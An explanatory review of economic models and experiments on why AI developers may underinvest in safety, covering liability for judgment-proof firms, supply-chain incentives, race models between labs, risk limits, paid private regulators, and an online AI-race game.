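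Shavell found that the type of liability matters. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts consider proper. Suppose courts regard the $300m measure as proper care. A firm that buys it then owes nothing after an accident, while a firm that skips it runs a 1% risk of losing everything it has. For a firm with $20bn, that is an expected loss of $200m, which is still less than the price of the measure. A firm with more than $30bn would buy it, compared with more than $60bn under strict liability. This advantage of the negligence rule depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which is harder for a new technology.

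The harm may also come late, or victims may be unable to prove who caused it. Delay matters because firms usually discount the future more heavily than governments do. The table shows the value of the $300m measure at annual discount rates of 10% for firms and 3% for society.

| Who values the measure | If the accident would come now | If it would come in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $500m | $372m |
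| A firm that could pay the full $100bn | $500m | $193m |
| A firm with $20bn | $100m | $39m |
| A firm with $20bn, if victims have a 50% chance of proving who was responsible | $50m | $19m |

With a ten-year delay, even a firm that could pay for all the damage would not buy the measure. For the firm with $20bn and a fair chance of escaping blame, the measure is worth about a twentieth of its value to society.

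Some precautions are worth nothing to a judgment-proof firm. Suppose that, instead of making the accident less likely, the firm could install an emergency shutdown system that cut the damage from $100bn to $50bn. Society would again gain $500m, but the firm would lose its $20bn in an accident either way. Other economists have shown that judgment-proof firms sometimes take more care than they should, contrary to Shavell's main result. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can never happen with precautions that only reduce the size of the harm.

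Both small and large AI companies can be judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell AI legal advice. They have little money and often limit their liability by contract, so even ordinary lawsuits may deter them too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that for firms with considerable assets, the problem arises only in large catastrophes. Friedman puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125bn and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company with $1 trillion could pay for eight Katrinas, but it would take into account only a sixteenth of the cost of such a pandemic.

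Friedman proposes making the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. If the firm in the example had four rivals of the same size, they would owe the remaining $80bn, so the $300m measure would be worth $400m to them. Adding the $100m it is worth to the firm gives the full $500m. The rivals would gain by contributing the other $200m of its cost, provided they knew about the measure and could agree on how to split that amount.

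### One model provider and many competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models these incentives in an AI supply chain. A single provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build it into their products. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay to prevent it. The provider isn't harmed by the accident, but it can charge more for access to a safer model.

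The players move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting with the competition for customers. Each unit that a firm sells costs it

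a + b ÷ N^β

Here, a is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model, and b is the additional cost of accidents with a model that has had no extra safety training. N is the effective number of training examples, and β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents. If β is 1, doubling the examples halves the accident cost. If β is 0.5, halving it takes four times as many.

The effective number of examples is N = k + n^ρ, where k is the number the firm adds and n is the number the provider has supplied, with the model's original safety counting as one example. The provider's examples suit the firm's business less well than its own, so Tsoy discounts them by raising n to a power ρ between 0 and 1. The firm then chooses

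k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the firm's cost for one more example, and A is the profit it loses when its cost per unit rises by a dollar. Under this formula, each firm aims for a total of k_m effective examples and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. If the provider has already supplied at least that many, the firm buys none.

Suppose β is 1, an example costs $100, and a firm with no extra safety training would lose $100m to accidents (A × b). Then k_m is the square root of $100m ÷ $100, which is 1,000 examples. At that point accidents cost the firm $100,000, and one more example would save it about $100, which is what the example costs. If ρ is 0.5 and the provider has supplied 10,000 examples, they count as 100, so the firm adds 900. If the provider has supplied a million, they count as 1,000, and the firm adds none.

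This calculation includes only costs that the firm itself pays. If half the cost of accidents fell on strangers, b would halve and the firm would stop at 707 examples. Fines that doubled the firm's accident cost would raise its target to 1,414.

#### What competition changes

Competition makes firms buy more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. When one agency's chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes, its costs fall and it takes customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. For five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β still equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 53% more safety training than a cartel of the same firms would choose.

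However, a cartel's choice is a low standard. Tsoy also calculates the level of safety that would be best for the firms, the provider and their customers together, and the five firms fall about 3% short of it. They would exceed it if there were more of them or if their products were more alike. This benchmark includes customers' gains from the products but not any direct harm to them from accidents. In an appendix, Tsoy adds that harm and finds that the best level of safety is then usually higher if training can prevent most of the harm. If training can't, making a product safer and therefore cheaper may increase total harm because people use it more.

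Total safety tends to fall at first as firms enter the market, then rises again once there are so many that the provider supplies all the training itself. Each additional firm takes some of the market, so the others sell less and gain less from a lower cost per unit. In the same example, going from two firms to ten would cut each firm's target by about a third. The provider, however, invests more as the number of firms grows, because a single investment improves every firm's product.

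The provider may nevertheless invest too little, because it pays for the training before it negotiates the fees. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it gets half of what its training is worth to the firms. With ρ at 0.5, it then supplies only a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry, as long as the firms are still adding their own. The firms would all gain if they jointly paid the provider to do more, but each bargains separately and has no reason to pay for the others. While the firms are still adding examples, they make up the difference and the product is no less safe, but each firm pays for the same work. Once the provider supplies all the training, its underinvestment can make the product less safe.

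#### What a minimum standard changes

Tsoy then adds a regulator that requires each firm's product to reach a minimum level of safety. In the example, a minimum of 800 training examples is not binding, because the firms already choose 1,000. A minimum of 2,000 makes the product safer and halves each firm's accident costs to $50,000, but it adds $100,000 to the firm's training bill, leaving it $50,000 worse off. If the minimum is very strict, firms may stop using the model. A moderate minimum can increase the industry's total profit by getting the provider to do more of the safety work.

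A safety minimum that applies only to the provider can fail to raise total safety, because the firms respond by doing less. If the regulator made the provider supply 250,000 examples instead of 10,000, they would count as 500 instead of 100, and each firm would cut its own examples from 900 to 500, leaving the total at 1,000. Likewise, moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the access fee, because the provider passes the cost on to the firms.

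Tsoy's model explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. It covers errors that are frequent, cheap enough for a firm to treat as a running cost, and decline smoothly with more training data. It assumes that the firms are alike, that the AI model does not let one of them drive the others out of business, and that inspectors enforce any rule perfectly. In effect, it assumes that the conditions for a working market mostly hold. Within those limits, it gives good reason to expect that companies using AI will pay to prevent everyday mistakes, and that competition will often make them pay more. It is much less relevant to rivalry between frontier developers. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which competition lowers their fees and leaves safety unchanged, but the extension includes no reward for being first.

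### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar supply chain and finds that a weak rule can be worse than no rule. In the simplest version of its model, a developer builds a general-purpose model with a certain level of safety, and a specialist improves it for a particular use. A safer final product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

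If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. The developer earns 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer can now stop its safety work, because the specialist will then have to supply all 0.49 to sell anything. The developer earns 0.245 and spends nothing, so it is better off than before the rule. The specialist barely breaks even, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

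By the same formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 would reduce safety in this example, and one just above 0.375 would reduce it by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, at least one weak rule on the specialist reduces safety whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. Simulations in which the companies also invest in performance gave similar results.

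Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function. The earlier model also leaves out competition between specialists and the details of bargaining. The result depends mainly on how the specialist is assumed to respond when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds the same 0.25 of safety however safe the developer's AI is, so any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe and costs the developer revenue. A rule removes that penalty by forcing the specialist to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, specialists that add their own training already top up to a fixed total, so a rule below that total doesn't give the developer any new opportunity to do less.

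Which assumption fits better depends on the fault. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, whoever built the underlying model. It can do little about a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen, which comes from the developer's own training. A rule that applies only to specialists therefore places responsibility for such dangers on the wrong company.

Laufer and colleagues also found that a rule binding both companies can raise both companies' profits. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without a regulator, neither company could trust the other to keep an agreement to do this. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only its usual 0.25. Each company gains because the rule also binds its partner, which gives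 companies a reason to ask for regulation besides raising their rivals' costs.

### The International AI Safety Report's account

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the scientific evidence that draws on more than 100 experts, lists market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. According to the report, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or when they fall on third parties. Its example is sexual imagery made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

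The review also describes the conditions for a lemons problem. Developers know what safety faults they found during training and how their models performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Developers' own knowledge is also incomplete, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid a particular kind of harm.

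Liability may not fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law can deal with AI, since the developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user may share responsibility for an accident. Victims may also be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, especially as companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. These problems make the firm less likely to ever pay for an accident, so the $300m measure is worth less to it.

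Competition can make these failures worse. According to Bengio and colleagues, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and governments that treat AI as a strategic asset may face the same choice between speed and safety. In their review, they mostly say that these pressures "may" distort decisions, without estimating by how much. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well these work in the long term.

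## Race models: what happens when being first is the prize

Race models are mathematical models in which developers gain by being first and trade safety against speed. Tsoy's supply-chain model has no reward for being first, which is one reason competition does so little damage in it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple race model that a lot of later work builds on.

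In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

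Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But with n equal teams it had a one-in-n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2, which means that the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

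| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each is less likely to win by being careful and so has less to lose by taking risks. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. If µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

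Information makes the race more dangerous because the leader can see how close the runner-up is. If all capabilities are public, the leader reduces its safety level, s, until the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. That happens at s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. With e = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the leader takes a 70% risk of disaster. But the teams in the model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use what they know to agree on restraint or to punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

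### Gan's three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which danger accumulates over time. Three AI labs go through a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

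Each lab's development creates a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe such as losing control of AI occurs if it hasn't happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the lab's capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, and Ḟ is how fast it rises. h(F) is the danger of using a model of that capability. k(F) × Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it is zero during a pause. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% share reduces every later hazard to about 36% of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

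A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends longer at that level. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the total danger. If safety knowledge didn't grow, delay would increase the total danger.

Gan asks how much danger a further month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He calls this amount the hurdle. For a racing lab it is

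N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. If a lab cared about the whole industry's losses, its hurdle would be r alone. But a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three labs, and each counts only its own third, so its hurdle is three times as high. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The rest of the formula describes the contest for a commercial prize. κ measures how strongly the prize favours early arrival, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value, which Gan sets at one half. With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of 33%. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle, far more than the hazard externality does.

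Under a common rule, every lab has the same research share, set at the level that maximises their joint value. This removes the contest, because the industry as a whole gains nothing when one lab overtakes another.

| Forces at work | Hurdle, per month of delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (the race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
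| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race, while the hazard externality remains, closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest after the externality is already gone closes only 39%, because each force makes the other stronger. The average of the two estimates is 65%.

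#### More safety research at the same speed

Gan then made every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The racing labs put all their remaining compute into capability research, raising its share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75.0% to 53.6%. When the labs also followed a common rule on research, the chance was 4.1%. But the common rule had already reduced it to 5.8% with 5% of compute going to safety, so almost all of the improvement came from going slower.

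By Gan's equations, the extra safety research would have cut the risk to about 46% if the labs had kept capability research at 50%. Speeding up cancelled about a quarter of that benefit. The benefit was also limited because Gan assumes that using five times as much compute on safety produces only about 1.6 times as much knowledge a month. If the extra compute produced more knowledge, the requirement would achieve more. The model also doesn't count revenue, so the labs could abandon their customers without losing anything, while real companies need customers to help pay for their chips.

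#### How far to trust the numbers

These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the model's results are comparisons with that speed.

The common rule is also more extreme than anything a government is likely to impose. Over 69 months the labs' compute would grow about 2,900-fold, though companies that had almost stopped improving their products might struggle to pay for it. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

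Gan repeated the calculations with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowered the risk to 3.8%, but the racing hurdle was only 1.7% a month. Removing the contest first closed 69% of the gap, but the contest's average contribution was 44%, so the hazard externality mattered more. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no positive κ makes labs choose the 50% share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push them beyond it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but Gan argues that his figure should be higher because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

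The length of the takeoff also matters. If it lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and cuts the risk from 75% to 4%. If it lasts less than about 13 months, the model can't reproduce the 50% share, and with κ held at its original value the labs race as fast as they can. Halving κ in the baseline slows the race to 29 months and reduces the risk to 49%. Racing is more dangerous than a common rule in all these cases, but how much more depends heavily on figures nobody has measured.

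#### One careful lab, and the White House Accord

If one lab alone cut its research to 0.06%, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one a common rule achieves. A voluntary promise to go slowly would not last, since every lab would gain by breaking it.

Gan applied this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits. The Accord doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so in the model they race as before. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety research, but the 25% requirement shows how little that may achieve while the race continues. Making the same audits compulsory would not change what a lab gains from speed.

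In the model, open source is as effective as a common rule if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and because each lab's research moves the whole industry forward, the lab bears the full danger it adds. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too.

### Does a greater danger make rivals slow down?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, found that two firms may hold back without government intervention if the danger is great enough. In their model, each firm can see its rival's progress and change its own speed at any time. A safety threshold advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, but beyond it a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

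For example, suppose that a firm developing at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year off its rival's. Suppose also that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and that the hazard is the same no matter how far a firm goes beyond the threshold. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster. When the hazard is below 5% a year, both firms gain more from racing than they lose from the added danger, so an agreement to hold back would fail.

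A firm whose rival is certain to race loses more by holding back, 10 points of growth a year, so racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 10%. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may end up either racing or holding back. Each would prefer that both hold back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Above 10%, holding back is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make holding back easier to sustain.

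Tan (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper about two states or companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform every human cognitive task. Suppose deployment costs $100bn and has a 50% chance of going well, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize worth V. If it goes badly, each side loses $10 trillion, whichever of them deployed. The leader's expected payoff is half of V, minus the $100bn cost and an expected loss of $5 trillion. The follower's is minus $5 trillion. Because the expected loss is the same for both, it doesn't affect the choice, and leading beats following whenever V exceeds $200bn.

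Yet deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds $10.2 trillion. Tan calls the range from $200bn to $10.2 trillion the "suicide region", because each side deploys there despite expecting a net loss. If the catastrophe would cost each side $20 trillion instead, the top of the range rises to $20.2 trillion but the bottom stays at $200bn, so a greater shared danger widens the region without deterring either side.

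It can even speed up the race if developers think they are safer than their rivals. In the example, a developer that puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 49% expects to save $100bn by deploying first. That saving covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that firms may race at an expected loss, but only above a critical number of firms. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms means more of them go to speed. Above that critical number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hurt them even if they dropped out.

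The effect of a limit on computing power depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, because some of the extra resources go into safety, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. It suggests this may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation, since a rule for everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

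#### Why the models disagree

Tan's result depends on his assumption that if one developer waits, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of catastrophe. In a nuclear standoff, however, a side that waits may well survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason not to attack. Tan also contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and can cooperate if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain.

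In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger immediately. In Gan's, a lab that slows down reduces its own contribution to the danger, and his equations imply that doubling every hazard would make labs go more slowly. Greater danger therefore restrains a developer to the extent that its own caution makes a catastrophe less likely. The first assumption better fits a developer with a clear lead, and the second better fits one whose rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system.

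The models also differ on whether knowing more about rivals makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its newest AI models until it releases them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects in a single race, calming developers while their rivals are far from deployment and then making them rush when one gets close.

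In race models, the effect of adding a firm depends on what that firm brings. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a new firm takes a share of the industry's existing resources, while in Gan's, each new lab brings its own compute. If each new lab also brings its own danger, each lab may do less research as more labs join, but total risk still increased in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

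### What an enforced risk limit would change

None of these papers works out how developers would race under an enforced risk limit, so we have to infer the answer from their equations. In the Armstrong model, if no team may take more than a 1% risk of disaster, five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' take a 1% risk instead of 60%. They still want to win, but they can no longer legally drop more precautions to do so, and the most capable team comes first.

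In Gan's model, a limit on the hazard would act as a speed limit. If λ may not exceed R, rearranging his equation gives the fastest permitted progress:

Ḟ ≤ (R × e^S − h(F)) ÷ k(F)

The permitted speed of development rises with S, the stock of safety knowledge, so safety research lets a lab develop faster. Suppose the limit on the hazard is 1% a month, and the current model alone would carry a hazard of 2% a month if the lab had no safety knowledge. A lab with 0.7 units of safety knowledge can develop only very slowly. A lab with 1.5 units is allowed to develop about three and a half times as fast as one with 1 unit.

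A risk limit rewards labs for solving safety problems, which is its main difference from requiring them to spend 25% of their compute on safety. Such a quota is a design standard, so it doesn't limit the resulting risk. Labs that meet it gain nothing from doing the research well, and they still win by spending everything else on speed. Under a risk limit, a lab held up by safety gains more from solving the safety problem than from increasing capability again, because it isn't allowed to use the added capability.

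A risk limit therefore wouldn't remove the gain from speed. A month's head start improves a lab's odds by the same amount whether it comes from better chips or earlier approval. The race would continue, but the prize would go to the first developer to comply, much as Tegmark expects. This supports his argument if the limit is binding and regulators can measure the risk. But a race to comply also creates several problems that are milder or absent under an ordinary pollution limit.

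A false approval would be extremely valuable. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and a lab can gain a year by deceiving the inspectors. On Gan's figures, its chance of winning rises from 33% to 55%, which is worth about $220 billion. If inspectors catch such deception one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2.2 trillion to deter it, more than most companies could pay. Disqualification is a stronger threat because it takes away the prize. Even so, if the lab had nothing else to lose, inspectors would have to catch about 40% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable.

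The limit would also need to cover systems that a developer uses internally, because in Gan's model danger comes from training and holding powerful systems. A rule that applied only to public releases would leave labs free to race to build systems they don't release.

Labs may also keep safety discoveries secret instead of licensing them. In a race for a single large prize, licensing a discovery that helps rivals win approval sooner could cost the inventor far more than it earns in fees.

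Finally, the limit has to apply to every serious competitor, including foreign ones. If each side in Tan's example believes that the rule will stop the other from deploying an unsafe system, neither loses anything by waiting, and the danger no longer cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting. Deploying then pays only if the prize exceeds $10.2 trillion, rather than $200bn. If either side thinks its rival will ignore the rule, the threshold falls back to $200bn.

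Tan proposes two other ways to reduce the pressure. The first is for developers to deposit money before deployment and lose it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Under his formula, removing the suicide region completely would require a deposit of twice what the catastrophe would cost each side, $20 trillion in the example, so he recommends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent. The second is for the winner to share the prize with the loser. In the example, the loser would need 49.5% of the prize to close the gap, so a token share would do little.

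### Regulatory markets and how to pay inspectors

All of this depends on inspectors who can tell whether a system meets the limit, and governments have few people with that expertise. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposed that governments create a market for this expertise. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the current version, in which the government decides what outcome it wants, with a number where possible. For example, it might require self-driving cars to crash less often than human drivers, or a chatbot to invent facts less often than a set rate.

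The government then licenses several private regulators to achieve those outcomes. Each AI company must choose one and follow its technical rules. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to invent better and cheaper tests, but they must keep showing the government that their methods deliver the required outcomes. Hadfield wants elected governments to decide how much risk is acceptable and specialists to work out how to measure and reduce it. Under an ordinary performance standard, each company would have to work out those methods for itself.

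Competition between regulators could also lower standards, because companies may prefer a lenient inspector. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied how government payments could prevent this. In their model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good inspection, and AI companies see that decision before choosing whether to develop safely. An unsafe company works faster and usually wins the market, but risks a disaster. If the regulator catches it, the penalty is being slowed to half the speed of a safe company.

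Suppose good inspection costs the regulator 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. The government has 1.2 units to offer for each company inspected. If it pays this as a bounty for every unsafe company caught, companies see that a regulator is good and behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and ends up 1 unit worse off than if it hadn't invested. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. Under bounties, the regulators stopped investing and the companies behaved as if nobody were inspecting them.

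The alternative is to pay every regulator and take the money back from those that miss unsafe conduct. A good regulator whose companies all behave safely keeps the 1.2 units, which leaves a profit of 0.2 after paying for inspection. A bad one, whose companies take advantage of it, ends up with nothing. In the simulations, many regulators invested in good inspection and deterred much of the unsafe conduct that bounties had not. The payment only has to slightly exceed the cost of good inspection.

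This arrangement has weaknesses too. If companies behave unsafely whoever inspects them, even a good regulator misses so much unsafe behaviour that it loses money and stops investing. Regulators can become complacent after a long period of good behaviour. If they catch too many unsafe companies, they deter risks that society would prefer companies to take. A detection rate of around 60% worked best with these figures, but it would need to be higher if accidents also harmed outsiders.

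The government must also find out when a regulator has missed something. The simulations assume that it can, but Bova and colleagues warn that it would need considerable monitoring capacity of its own. Complaints and accidents would soon expose a regulator that missed common faults. But if a catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, a regulator could approve unsafe systems for decades and collect every payment, unless the government checked its work without waiting for a disaster.

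## Experiments: racing players and paid auditors

The race models assume that people give up safety for speed when a rival is close. Bova and colleagues' model of private regulators assumes that inspectors do what their fees reward. Researchers have tested the first assumption in an online game with small cash prizes, and an assumption close to the second in a two-year trial with Indian factories.

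### A race for 100 points

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a technology race against one rival. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. A race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when it would end.

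Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Tied players faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

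The maximum setback therefore works like an expected penalty for cutting corners. The table shows how many points a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
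| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A higher maximum risk makes playing Unsafe every round unattractive, but it hardly reduces the reward for playing Unsafe once. One Unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe, and it carries only a 10% risk even when the maximum is 90%. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who always plays Safe earns less than one who copies the rival, whatever the maximum.

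Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, filing them publicly before collecting the data. They expected people to play Unsafe less often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by an earlier choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

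They then added the group with a 10% maximum, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The new group also played later than the others, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. So the experiment offers only weak evidence that a larger private risk made people more careful.

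### What players responded to

When both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was a response to the rival's last move. In their fullest regression, if a player in a level race had just played Safe and would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival, that player would choose Unsafe about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move by the rival. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

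The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step ahead lowered a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 43%. This effect was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

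Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind, but the game's rules may explain it more simply. Only winners and tied players can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the higher payment for Unsafe at no risk. A judgment-proof firm, which has too few assets to pay damages, is in much the same position.

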